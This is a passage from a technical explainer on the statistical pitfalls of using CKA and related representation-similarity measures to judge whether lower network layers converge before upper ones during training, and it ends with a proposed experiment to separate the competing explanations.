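$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\left(m\,c^2\sqrt d/n\right)^2}}$$

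With 10,000 inputs and $d=25$, these are the distances that cut CKA to 0.5:

| Inputs that shift together | Distance, in typical lengths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 2 |

This helps explain why a single image had to move so much further than a whole class in the CIFAR-10 test.

An outlier raises the CKA score if it is present in both representations. Two checkpoints that have nothing in common except one input, which lies 59 typical lengths from the rest in both, have a CKA score of about 0.75. The same outlier can halve the score of two nearly identical checkpoints if it is present in only one of them.

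The next layer may not respond to the shift at all. A neuron in that layer with incoming weights $w$ receives

$$w\cdot(x+cv)=w\cdot x+c\,(w\cdot v)$$

If $w$ is perpendicular to $v$, the last term is zero however large $c$ is. If this holds for every neuron in the next layer, the shift doesn't affect any layer above. Davari and colleagues point out that a layer can easily introduce such a shift and that the next layer's weights can just as easily cancel it.

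Using a different kernel does not reliably help. Davari and colleagues generated two separate clouds of 10,000 points each and moved one away from the other without changing its shape. CKA quickly fell below 0.2 with both the linear kernel and a Gaussian kernel, which gives more weight to nearby points. Only a very narrow Gaussian kernel was unaffected, but it compares only the closest inputs, so it reveals much less about the representation as a whole.

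To check for a single outlier, a researcher can centre the activations, measure the length of each input's activation, and divide the longest by the typical length. With 10,000 inputs, a ratio of 5 is harmless but a ratio of 60 is not. The researcher should then recompute the score without the input that has the longest activation, since removing one input in 10,000 should not visibly change a sound convergence curve.

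### Blocks of layers with the same dominant inputs

Groups of outliers also arise in ordinary training. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied residual networks that were large relative to their training data, in which many neighbouring layers can have CKA scores close to 1 with one another. These scores form a bright square block in a heat map. In each layer of the block, the first principal component carries most of the variance, and this component is nearly the same across the layers. CKA between two such layers is then close to the squared overlap of their first components, $\langle u_X^1,u_Y^1\rangle^2$, and the other components contribute little.

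To find out what this component represented, Nguyen and colleagues measured each test image's value along it. Most values were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger. The images with these large values had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. The researchers then filled whole images with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel, and these plain images produced even larger activations than the photographs.

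Nguyen and colleagues also removed the most dominant 10 percent of images and recalculated CKA. The block disappeared in all three runs they examined, and in one, removing 1 percent was enough. Most of the apparent similarity between layers had come from a small set of images with similar backgrounds.

Nguyen and colleagues also followed a 110-layer network through 300 epochs of training. When they compared the layers within each checkpoint, part of the block was visible after the first epoch, and the heat map changed little after epoch 20. The layers in the block were still far from their state in the finished network, though, especially in the first half of training. The dominant images also kept changing. An image that was dominant at the end had much smaller activations at some earlier epochs, and the representations differed most from their final state at those epochs.

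A convergence curve for one of these layers may therefore mostly show which images are dominant at each checkpoint. A dip could mean that the dominant images have changed from ones with blue backgrounds to ones with white backgrounds, while the features the network uses to classify images have barely changed. The layers in a block should also have nearly identical curves because they have the same first component, so fifty curves provide little more evidence about the order of convergence than one.

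The blocks do not seem to be necessary for good performance. When Nguyen and colleagues penalised any first component that carried more than 20 percent of the variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall. Davari and colleagues later trained wide versions of a 34-layer residual network until their heat maps resembled that of a narrow one, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 had neither blocks nor dominant images, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study language models.

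To run this check in a checkpoint study, the researcher can rank the images by their values along the first component, both at the checkpoint and in the finished network, then remove every image in the top 10 percent of either ranking and recompute the curve. Debiasing does not replace this step, since Nguyen and colleagues were already using debiased CKA.

### Very large activations in transformers

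In transformers, a few neurons in the residual stream take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical, mostly at a single position, usually the first token. Researchers call these values massive activations.

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked massive activations in nine Pythia models. They were absent before training. By the end, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 times in the 12-billion-parameter model.

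The ratio rose quickly in the first one to three layers and the last one or two, peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000 training steps, and then fell. In the middle layers, it became much larger and was still rising at the end of training. This difference was clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

Massive activations settle in particular neurons early in training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that in the 410-million-parameter model, the three neurons with the largest final values were already the top three by about step 4,000. The ratio of the largest activation to the median had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that once massive activations appear in an early layer, the residual stream carries them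 into later layers, and that this mostly stops without the residual connections.

None of these studies measured CKA, so what follows about convergence curves is an inference. Suppose a researcher runs ten texts of 1,000 tokens each through a layer with 1,024 neurons and a participation ratio of 25. In the finished model, one neuron reaches 1,000 times the median at the first token of every text. The activations at those ten tokens are then about 21 times the typical length (assuming that the other values follow a bell curve). The formula for shifted inputs gives these CKA scores with the finished layer:

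| Checkpoint | CKA with the finished layer |
|---|---|
| No massive activation yet, everything else final | 0.41 |
| Massive activation at full size, everything else unrelated | 0.83 |

When the massive activation appears, the curve must jump from 0.41 or less to at least 0.83, whatever the rest of the layer is doing. After that, everything else the layer learns can add at most 0.17, which could easily look like a plateau. If the activation grows slowly, the jump becomes a gradual rise. Because the residual stream carries the activation to later layers, the curves of many layers could also jump at the same step.

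Such a jump would greatly overstate the effect on the network. McClendon and colleagues explain that each block first normalises its input, so an activation's size matters much less to the block than its direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that normalisation turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors in Llama and Qwen models. If a massive activation grew from 500 to 1,000 times the median, the next block's calculation would hardly change, but the CKA score could change a lot. Models can still depend on these activations. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing them could make a model fail, while replacing them with their average values preserved its function.

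The risk of distortion is greatest for curves computed from the residual stream. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared separate component outputs, where the distortion should be strongest in the few components that write the massive activations. Whitening, which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used, removes most of the distortion.

Comparisons between seeds could also be misleading. McClendon and colleagues found that three seeds of the 410-million-parameter model shared none of their top three neurons. CKA does not depend on which neuron is involved, so two seeds with massive activations at the same token could score high even if they otherwise differed considerably. The token position of these activations also varied between some seeds, which would lower the score instead.

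To test whether a massive activation caused a jump in the convergence curve, a researcher can plot the ratio of the largest activation to the median beside the curve. If the two change together, the researcher should recompute CKA without the affected tokens, or after applying the model's own normalisation to the activations. If the jump then disappears, the massive activation caused it.

### Too few inputs

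When there are few inputs relative to neurons, the diagonal of the table of input similarities inflates CKA. The diagonal contains each input's similarity to itself, which is always positive and in a wide layer is usually much larger than the other entries. Two tables with large diagonals have a high cosine similarity even if their other entries are unrelated.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation from earlier statistical work. For two unrelated matrices of random numbers with $N$ inputs and $P_1$ and $P_2$ neurons,

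$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{P_1P_2}{\sqrt{\big(P_1^2+(N+1)P_1\big)\big(P_2^2+(N+1)P_2\big)}}$$

If both have $P$ neurons, this simplifies to $P/(P+N+1)$:

| Inputs | Neurons | CKA of unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 16,384 | 0.94 |

The last row matches the convolutional layer in the SVCCA tutorial when each image position counts as a separate neuron. CKA becomes gradually less reliable as layers widen, whereas CCA, according to the width theorem, becomes useless beyond a definite point.

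Real layers are less affected because a few directions carry most of their variance. If we shuffle the inputs of one representation so that its rows no longer match the other's, the average CKA score over all possible shuffles is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_X\,d_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two representations on those $n$ inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this chance level is 0.025 if both participation ratios are 25, and 0.2 if both are 200. The participation ratio differs between layers and can change during training, so part of the shape of a convergence curve may come from a changing chance level.

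Murphy and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by comparing image networks with recordings of people's brains. They shuffled brain scans of responses to 720 images so that each scan was paired with the wrong image. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for the shuffled scans, and not at all for shuffled magnetic recordings of brain activity. Debiased CKA was close to zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired scans.

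Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal. It starts with the table of similarities $A=XX^\top$, sets its diagonal to zero and centres the other entries:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}A_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}A_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

The diagonal of $\tilde A$ stays at zero. After doing the same with $B=YY^\top$, the score is the cosine similarity of the two new tables:

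$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde A_{ij}\tilde B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde B_{ij}^2}}$$

It can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and small negative values are normal for unrelated representations.

A small bias remains even so. The correction removes the bias from the numerator and from each sum in the denominator, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. In November 2026, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. They studied a related distance that avoids the division:

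$$\text{CKD}^2=\langle K,K\rangle+\langle H,H\rangle-2\langle K,H\rangle$$

Here $K$ and $H$ are the centred similarity tables for the two representations, each divided by its number of neurons. The angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and averaging the products. Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimator, so the squared distance has one too. If a study uses every neuron in a layer, dividing the sums in the debiased CKA formula by $n(n-3)$ and by the numbers of neurons gives these estimates. Brain recordings include only some of the neurons, so Xiong and colleagues add a second correction.

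They also proved a bound on the random error. With $M$ inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ sampled neurons, let $\varepsilon=1/M+1/N_X+1/N_Y$. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

$$\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$$

The estimate becomes more precise as the two representations become more alike, which is useful for comparing late checkpoints. More varied inputs do not make the error fall more slowly.

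Centered kernel distance has the disadvantage of depending on overall scale. In the four-input example, the tables for the early checkpoint and late A give a squared distance of $82+82-2\times81=2$, apart from a constant factor. Doubling every activation in late A multiplies its table by four and raises the result to 746, while CKA stays at 0.99. This matters because the scale of activations changes during training. McClendon and colleagues found that it rose and then fell in their language model, and that weight decay caused the fall. Xiong and colleagues recommend using several measures together and do not argue that this distance is better than the others.

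Computing the debiased curve once with all the inputs and once with half of them is a good check for small-sample bias. The two curves should nearly coincide. A researcher can also shuffle the inputs of the final representation to calculate a chance level for every layer and checkpoint.

The chance level has to be computed with the same procedure as the score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) examined studies that compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score. The highest of many scores has a higher chance level, which also grows with the number of directions that share the variance. For the LLaMA-1 language models, CKA rose with model size before they corrected for this and fell with model size afterwards. When they compared language models at a fixed depth instead, the correction did not reverse the trend. A convergence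 curve that compares each layer only with itself avoids this problem, but one that searches for the best-matching final layer at each checkpoint does not.

### Tokens from the same text

The debiasing formula and the analysis by Xiong and colleagues both assume that the inputs are independent. Tokens from one text are not independent, because they concern the same topic and, in a model that predicts the next word, each token's activations also depend on the tokens before it. Ten thousand tokens from ten texts may therefore contain much less information than ten thousand tokens each taken from a different text. This could affect CKA, but no study cited here has measured by how much.

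Suppose a layer's activations depended only on the text, so that within each of ten texts, all 1,000 tokens had the same activation. There would be 10,000 rows but only ten different inputs. Debiasing removes the 10,000 comparisons of a token with itself, but these are only 0.1 percent of the table's ten million comparisons between tokens of the same text. Two unrelated layers of this kind, each with 1,000 neurons, could then have a debiased CKA score of about 0.99, roughly what the approximation for random data gives for ten inputs without debiasing. Real tokens differ within a text, so the effect must be smaller, but it should be greatest in layers that mostly represent the topic.

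Convolutional networks have a similar problem when each position in an image counts as a separate input. The 256,000 rows in the SVCCA tutorial come from only 1,000 photographs, and neighbouring positions often show parts of the same object.

The simplest check is to recompute the curve with one randomly chosen token from each of many texts. If there are too few texts for that, the researcher can estimate the chance level by shuffling whole texts of equal length, keeping the tokens within each text in order. Error bars should also come from repeatedly resampling whole texts. Xiong and colleagues warn that resampling is unreliable for their centered kernel distance when two representations are almost identical. Its error bars are therefore least trustworthy at the end of training, when a researcher most wants to know whether a layer has stopped changing.

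## Why lower layers can appear to finish first

Even if every layer learned at the same speed, the convergence curves could show the lower layers finishing first. Lower layers already resemble the input before training, changes in lower layers also change the activations of the layers above, and every layer must match the last checkpoint by the end of the run. Some evidence for a real difference between layers avoids these problems, but it is weaker than one would expect from the convergence curves.

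### Layers that resemble the input

An untrained layer mixes its inputs at random, but this roughly preserves which inputs are alike. Two photographs with similar pixels get similar activations almost regardless of the weights. Each additional layer distorts these similarities further, so the lowest layers preserve them best.

Kapoor and colleagues measured this effect by comparing separately initialised image networks before and after training. Training raised the average Procrustes alignment by 145 percent in the lower half of the networks and by 494 percent in the upper half. Before training, alignment was therefore about 41 percent of its final value in the lower half, but only about 17 percent in the upper half.

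Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how far shared inputs can raise CKA. They made two randomised networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18, and compared the first layers. They did the same for a network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10:

| Pair of first layers | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
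|---|---|---|
| Two randomised networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained and fine-tuned network | 0.95 | 0.72 |

According to CKA, the randomised networks were the more similar pair. Deconfounded CKA reversed the order by removing the similarity that the inputs already had:

1. Compute the table of similarities between the raw inputs, $K_0$, and the same table for the layer, $K$.
2. Find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits $K$, and subtract it:

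$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle},\qquad dK=K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

3. Remove the negative eigenvalues of $dK$ and rescale it, because CKA requires a table that some set of activations could have produced.
4. Compute CKA from the two corrected tables.

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ means multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the products. In an invented example, a lower layer's table is three parts input similarity and one part its own, both at a checkpoint and at the end of training. If the layer's own part at the checkpoint is unrelated to its own part at the end, CKA is $9/(9+1)=0.9$. An upper layer with one part input similarity and three parts its own gets $1/(1+9)=0.1$. Subtracting the input similarity gives 0 for both layers (ignoring step 3), because nothing either layer has developed of its own by the checkpoint remains at the end of training.

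The 0.99 is an extreme case. Cui and colleagues used only 20 images for this comparison, and small samples inflate CKA. If each layer's variance were spread over about five directions, shuffling the images would still give a CKA of $5/19$, or 0.26.

In a larger experiment on the full CIFAR-10 test set, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth blocks of ResNet-18, deconfounded CKA distinguished all of the trained pairs from the random ones, while CKA distinguished none. Neither measure distinguished any in the four blocks above. The random weights in this test were much larger than those of an ordinary untrained network, so the scores are a poor guide to where a real convergence curve starts.

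In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues had found a clearer difference between trained and untrained networks. They compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten trained on CIFAR-100 and ten untrained ones. On both sets of test images, the early layers of networks trained on different datasets were similar to one another and much less similar to those of the untrained networks. Early layers therefore do learn something that CKA can detect.

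Cui and colleagues say that ordinary CKA is adequate when all the comparisons use one dataset, since deconfounded CKA then leads to similar conclusions. But their examples compare different networks on the same data. Testing for bottom-up convergence means comparing layers at different depths, which inherit different amounts of similarity from the input, so using one dataset doesn't remove the confound.

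Deconfounding also changes what CKA measures. If a trained first layer mostly preserves the similarities between photographs, the untrained layer was already close to its final state. The high CKA score correctly reflects that closeness, but it isn't evidence that the layer learned quickly.

### Correcting for the starting score

Suppose a lower layer's score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 in the first tenth of training, while an upper layer's rises from 0.10 to 0.82. The lower layer reaches 0.90 first, but it has closed only half of its initial gap to 1.0, while the upper layer has closed 80 percent. The raw score might matter more to someone deciding which layer to freeze, but the share of the gap closed is more relevant to a claim about learning speed.

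The share of the gap closed is also an imperfect measure of speed, because it depends on the scale of the score. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and measuring the angle instead gives different shares. The lower layer's angle falls from 36.9 to 25.8 degrees, closing 30 percent of its gap, while the upper layer's falls from 84.3 to 34.9 degrees, closing 59 percent. The upper layer is still ahead, but for two layers with closer results, switching to the angle could reverse their order.

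The correction also becomes unreliable for a layer that starts very close to its final state. If the starting score is 0.98, an error of 0.01 in a later score changes the share of the gap by 50 percentage points. The first layer of ResNet-18 scored close to 1 throughout the run that Sharon and Dar studied, so it would be better to report that the layer changed little and leave its speed undetermined.

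### Changes inherited from below

A layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, so an upper layer's representation can change even if its own weights stay fixed. Suppose at some checkpoint each layer's output would have a similarity of 0.9 to its final output if the layer received its final input. If these similarities multiply from layer to layer, layer $\ell$ has a score of $0.9^\ell$. The first five layers then score 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59, although all five are equally far from finished.

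Multiplication is a reasonable approximation if a layer's variance is spread evenly over many directions and each layer scrambles a different random tenth of them. In that case, 59 percent of the directions are still intact after five layers.

The same model can produce a full set of convergence curves. Let each layer's own similarity start at 0.6, and let its distance from 1 halve every epoch:

| Epoch | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
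|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Every layer learned at exactly the same speed, but layer 1 reaches a score of 0.9 at epoch 2, layer 3 at epoch 4 and layer 5 at epoch 5, which looks like bottom-up convergence. The pattern remains after correcting for each layer's starting score. By epoch 2, layer 1 has closed 75 percent of the gap between its starting and final scores, and layer 5 only 56 percent.

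The main objection to this model is that layers can compensate for one another. The next layer's weights can cancel an invertible linear change in the layer below, so the lower layer's CKA score may fall while nothing changes above it. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* includes the simplest possible example, a network with one weight in each of two layers and the loss

$$(1-w_1w_2)^2$$

Any pair of weights whose product is 1 is a perfect solution. Training could move the network from $(1,1)$ to $(2,0.5)$ without changing its output, so the output would have converged while both weights were still changing.

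Compensation could make an upper layer settle before a lower one, which may partly explain the exception that Raghu and colleagues found in the top layer of their image networks. The 0.59 in the example therefore assumes that no layer compensates.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that changes in different layers do add up, though less regularly than in the model. The researchers averaged the weights of two separately trained ResNet-18 networks, one layer at a time. Averaging any single layer hardly raised the loss, but averaging every layer at once damaged the network badly. When they averaged the layers cumulatively, from the bottom up or from the top down, the middle layers caused most of the damage.

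One possible correction for inherited change is to subtract the similarity table of the layer below instead of the input's. Cui and colleagues found that this helped distinguish trained from random networks in the deep blocks, but they were wary of it because it discards what all the earlier layers contributed.

### Learning-rate decay and the last checkpoint

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and the smaller steps make late checkpoints resemble the last one whether or not the layers have finished learning.

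*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) found this pattern in a 16-layer OLMo 2 model, which has 267 public checkpoints. The checkpoints' structures were dissimilar while the learning rate was high and converged as it fell to zero. The cause isn't certain, because OLMo 2 also switches to a different mixture of training text for the stage when the rate falls to zero.

A falling learning rate affects all the layers at once, but combined with inherited change, it can make lower layers appear to finish first. For example, large steps might keep each layer's own similarity to its final state at 0.97, and small steps might raise it to 0.997. The score of layer 1 would then rise by less than 0.03, while the score of layer 12 would rise from $0.97^{12}=0.69$ to $0.997^{12}=0.96$. The upper layer would appear to finish learning late in the run, even though only the size of the steps had changed.

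Using the last checkpoint as the reference can make a layer look as if it is converging even when it isn't settling toward any particular state. If a layer's weights followed a random walk throughout training, their average squared distance from their final values would be proportional to the number of steps left, so the layer would seem to approach its final state steadily. If training had stopped halfway, the same weights would have seemed to approach their values at that point instead.

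Comparing the checkpoints with several references can show whether a layer has settled or is still drifting. A layer that settled at 20 percent of training should have nearly the same similarity curve up to that point whether the reference comes from 60, 80 or 100 percent, whereas the curve of a drifting layer will depend on the reference. Another check is to continue the run at a constant learning rate, because a settled layer should stay where it is even if the learning rate isn't reduced.

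Measures that do not use a model's own last checkpoint have given little support to a strict bottom-up order in language models. The three phases in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* appeared at every depth. Kapoor and colleagues compared the bottom, middle and top of Pythia models trained from different seeds, using all 154 checkpoints. At all three depths, alignment between seeds rose until about 8 to 10 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly while the models' predictions kept improving. These studies measured the spread of variance and the similarity between seeds, so a layer could still reach its own final representation earlier than the layer above it.

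### Following the weights

Measuring how far a layer's weights are from their final values avoids two of the problems with activations, because the weights do not contain the output of the layers below or the similarities between inputs.

*Separation of time scales and direct computation of weights* (2017) measured this distance for each layer over 100 recorded steps on three datasets. The first layer approached its final weights fastest on all three, but the higher layers did not always follow in order. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the second layer was slightly slower than the fully connected layer. The researchers noted that the second layer had more parameters. This matters because they used total distance, which tends to be larger for layers with more weights.

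*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) measured each layer's convergence by the angle between its current and final weights, which does not grow with the size of the layer. The model was a three-layer transformer trained for 400,000 steps to predict sequences from a random number generator. The input embeddings reached a usable form first, and after that the layers above them began to change faster.

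In a second run, the transformer started from weights trained on a smaller version of the same problem. Its embeddings became usable almost immediately, and the upper layers began adapting at once. This suggests that poor embeddings had delayed the upper layers in the first run. But the earlier training had also prepared the upper layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the embeddings alone. The result may not apply to ordinary language models, since the embeddings of rare words in Pythia kept changing long after early training.

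Weight distances also depend on the last checkpoint and the learning rate, and they count changes that have no effect on the network's output. A layer that barely moves is always close to its final weights, so it can look nearly converged from the start of training.

Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?* that the difference in speed is real. They report that shallow layers tend to converge faster than deep ones, a pattern they call Layer Convergence Bias. They attribute this to the loss having flatter minima with respect to the shallow layers' weights, which they say makes the gradient change less between points, so that each step is a better guide to the next.

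Flatness doesn't always speed up learning, as a single weight is enough to show. If the loss near its minimum has curvature $h$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta h$:

| $\eta h$ | Error after one step, as a multiple of the old error |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 |

At 1.9, the weight overshoots the minimum and swings back and forth, so it converges much faster at a flatter minimum with a value of 0.5. At an even flatter minimum, it converges slowly again. In this simple case, Chen and colleagues' explanation works if the deep layers are close to overshooting and the shallow ones are not. The order in which layers converge might then depend on the learning rate. Noise from small training batches could also favour the flatter layers, because it disturbs steep directions more.

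### What theory predicts

Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, are the easiest to analyse. The two-weight example is already enough to show how a difference in speed can arise. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights follow

$$\dot w_1=2w_2(1-w_1w_2),\qquad \dot w_2=2w_1(1-w_1w_2)$$

where the dot means the rate of change. Each weight's speed depends on the size of the *other* weight, and $w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays constant throughout training. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal and finish together.

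If the lower weight starts at 1 and the upper one at 0.1, they end at about 1.27 and 0.79. When the upper weight is halfway to its final value, the lower weight has covered only a third of its distance but is closer to its final value (0.18 away, compared with 0.34). The two ways of reading a convergence curve again give different orders. Swapping the starting values would swap the results, so the order depends on the starting sizes, not on depth.

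In larger linear networks, the order of learning may depend more on directions in the data than on layers. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) argues that these networks learn the strongest principal components first. Part of the analysis tracks how the rest of the network rescales each layer's gradient, and ten five-layer networks showed a similar trend at every depth. If this carried over to ordinary networks, each layer would settle its strong directions early and its weak ones late. Layers with different shares of strong directions would then have different CKA curves even if they learned at the same pace.

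Theories of gradient size conflict on which layers move faster. *On architectural choices in deep learning* (2017) argues that backpropagation, the procedure that passes gradients down from the output, moves lower layers more slowly than higher ones. A lower layer might then look finished because it has hardly moved. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* points out that this argument contradicts other accounts of bottom-up training. It is unclear whether lower layers stop changing because they have reached a good state or because useful gradients no longer reach them.

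In networks with normalisation layers, the gradients can instead grow as they pass down through the network, so the lower layers start learning faster. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) analyses the effective learning rate, which accounts for the size of a layer's weights as well as the size of its steps. It proves that under any constant learning rate, the ratio between the layers' effective rates approaches 1, although above a critical learning rate the differences first widen. The theorem is evidence against a permanent difference in speed between layers, but a temporary difference at the start could still determine which layer settles first. The theorem also does not cover how much each layer has to change before it settles.

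There is a related dispute about what the layers learn. Chen and colleagues report that shallow layers tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function, which change slowly as the input changes, while deep layers learn the high-frequency parts. Since networks generally learn low frequencies first, this would fit a bottom-up order. *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (2021) predicts almost the reverse. It considers training one layer at a time, and describes the effect of layer $\ell$ by

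$$\kappa^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\langle\nabla_{\theta_\ell}f(x),\nabla_{\theta_\ell}f(x')\rangle$$

The analysis measures how much a small training step on input $x$, using only one layer's weights $\theta_\ell$, changes the output $f$ at another input $x'$. It predicts that training an early layer favours high frequencies more than training a late layer does. Both accounts could be right, since a layer may learn different frequencies when it trains with the others than when it trains alone. But the frequency argument can't establish which layers converge first until someone reconciles the two.

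### Lower layers that improve again

In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that lower layers cannot finish on their own. In one experiment, they trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 epochs, until it stopped improving, while layers 2 to 5 stayed frozen. They then trained all the layers together for another 120 epochs, and the first layer's features improved again.

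They explain this with a target function that has a large simple part, $p=x_1^4+2x_2^4$, and a small complicated part built from it:

$$p+\tfrac{1}{10}\,(p+x_3^2)^2$$

Ideally, the lower layers would learn $p$ and the upper layers would build the rest of the target from it. But lower layers that train alone fit the whole target as closely as they can, so they might instead learn $(x_1^2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2+2x_2^4$, which mixes in some of $x_3$. Once the upper layers learn the complicated part of the target, it no longer contributes to the error, and the lower layers can drop $x_3$.

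Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for networks whose neurons square their inputs. Let $\alpha_\ell$ be the importance of layer $\ell$'s contribution to the target, which shrinks with depth. If the first $\ell$ layers have been trained to an error of $\varepsilon$, the squared error in the features of a lower layer $\ell'$ is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\varepsilon^2}{\alpha_{\ell'}^2}$$

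For example, suppose layers 2, 3 and 4 have importances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. With only layer 2 trained, the bound on the error in its features is 0.01, ignoring $\varepsilon$. After layer 3 has also learned its part, the bound falls to 0.0001.

This theory is compatible with an approximate bottom-up order. The lower layers come close to their final representations first, and the later corrections can be small enough to barely affect a CKA score but still matter for accuracy. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained convolutional networks one layer at a time from the bottom, fixing each layer before moving on, accuracy was much worse than with joint training. In moderately wide networks, it stopped improving after the third layer. Methods such as Freeze Training avoid some of this loss because they train the lower layers together with the upper ones before freezing them.

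The proof covers a special class of target functions, a modified training method and networks whose depth grows extremely slowly with the size of the input. The AlexNet experiment is also unusual, because in ordinary training the first layer never has to converge beneath frozen random layers.

One experiment suggests that upper layers can also learn too early. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) trained language models with 270 million parameters and initially reduced the learning rate for only the query and key weights in the upper half of the network. These weights determine which earlier tokens each attention component reads. Keeping the rate low for just the first 3 to 6 percent of training was enough to get most of the benefit. Across three pairs of runs, the final loss was 0.019 lower on average. Halving the learning rate of the whole network made the results worse, so slower training in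 general does not explain the gain.

The upper layers in these models evidently began to settle before the lower ones had finished, and the models did slightly better when the researchers delayed the upper layers. The benefit was small in models with gated feed-forward components, another common transformer design. Whether the lower layers should settle first, and whether they do so without help, may therefore depend on the architecture.

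### An experiment to separate the explanations

A study could test these explanations together by training each network with at least two learning-rate schedules and several seeds, saving checkpoints frequently. For every layer, it would record the score at step zero, the share of the gap closed since then, and how far the weights are from their final values, as a fraction of the initial distance. It would recompute the activation scores with debiased CKA, deconfounded CKA, the Procrustes distance and mean CCA, using many more inputs than neurons.

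The most informative addition would be to give each checkpoint layer the input it receives in the finished network. Let $F_\ell^t$ be layer $\ell$ with its weights from step $t$, and let $T$ be the last step. Two new scores separate a layer's own change from the change it inherits:

$$\text{own}=s\big(F_\ell^t(R_{\ell-1}(T)),\,R_\ell(T)\big),\qquad \text{inherited}=s\big(F_\ell^T(R_{\ell-1}(t)),\,R_\ell(T)\big)$$

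The own-change score is computed with an old layer on top of finished ones, and the inherited-change score with a finished layer on top of old ones. In the five-layer example, the own-change score is 0.9 at every depth, which correctly shows that all the layers are equally far along. The inherited-change score for layer 5 is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

The explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the bottom-up order | Expected result |
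|---|---|
| Similarity already present in the inputs | The order weakens after deconfounding or correcting for the untrained score |
| Changes inherited from below | The order disappears from the own-change scores |
| Learning-rate decay | The upper layers' late rise moves when the schedule changes |
| Choice of the last checkpoint | The order changes with the reference checkpoint |
| Faster learning in lower layers | The order remains in the own-change scores and the relative weight distances, under every schedule |

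Compensation can make the own-change score misleadingly low. If a lower layer has rotated since step $t$ and the layer above has adjusted, the old upper layer will receive inputs in the wrong orientation and score low, even though the two layers worked well together at step $t$. To check for this, the researcher can rotate the finished lower layer's activations to match the checkpoint's as closely as possible before passing them up, then compare the scores with and without the rotation. A more flexible map, like the trainable layer in model stitching, would correct more kinds of mismatch, but it could also do some of what the old layer had not yet learned to do.
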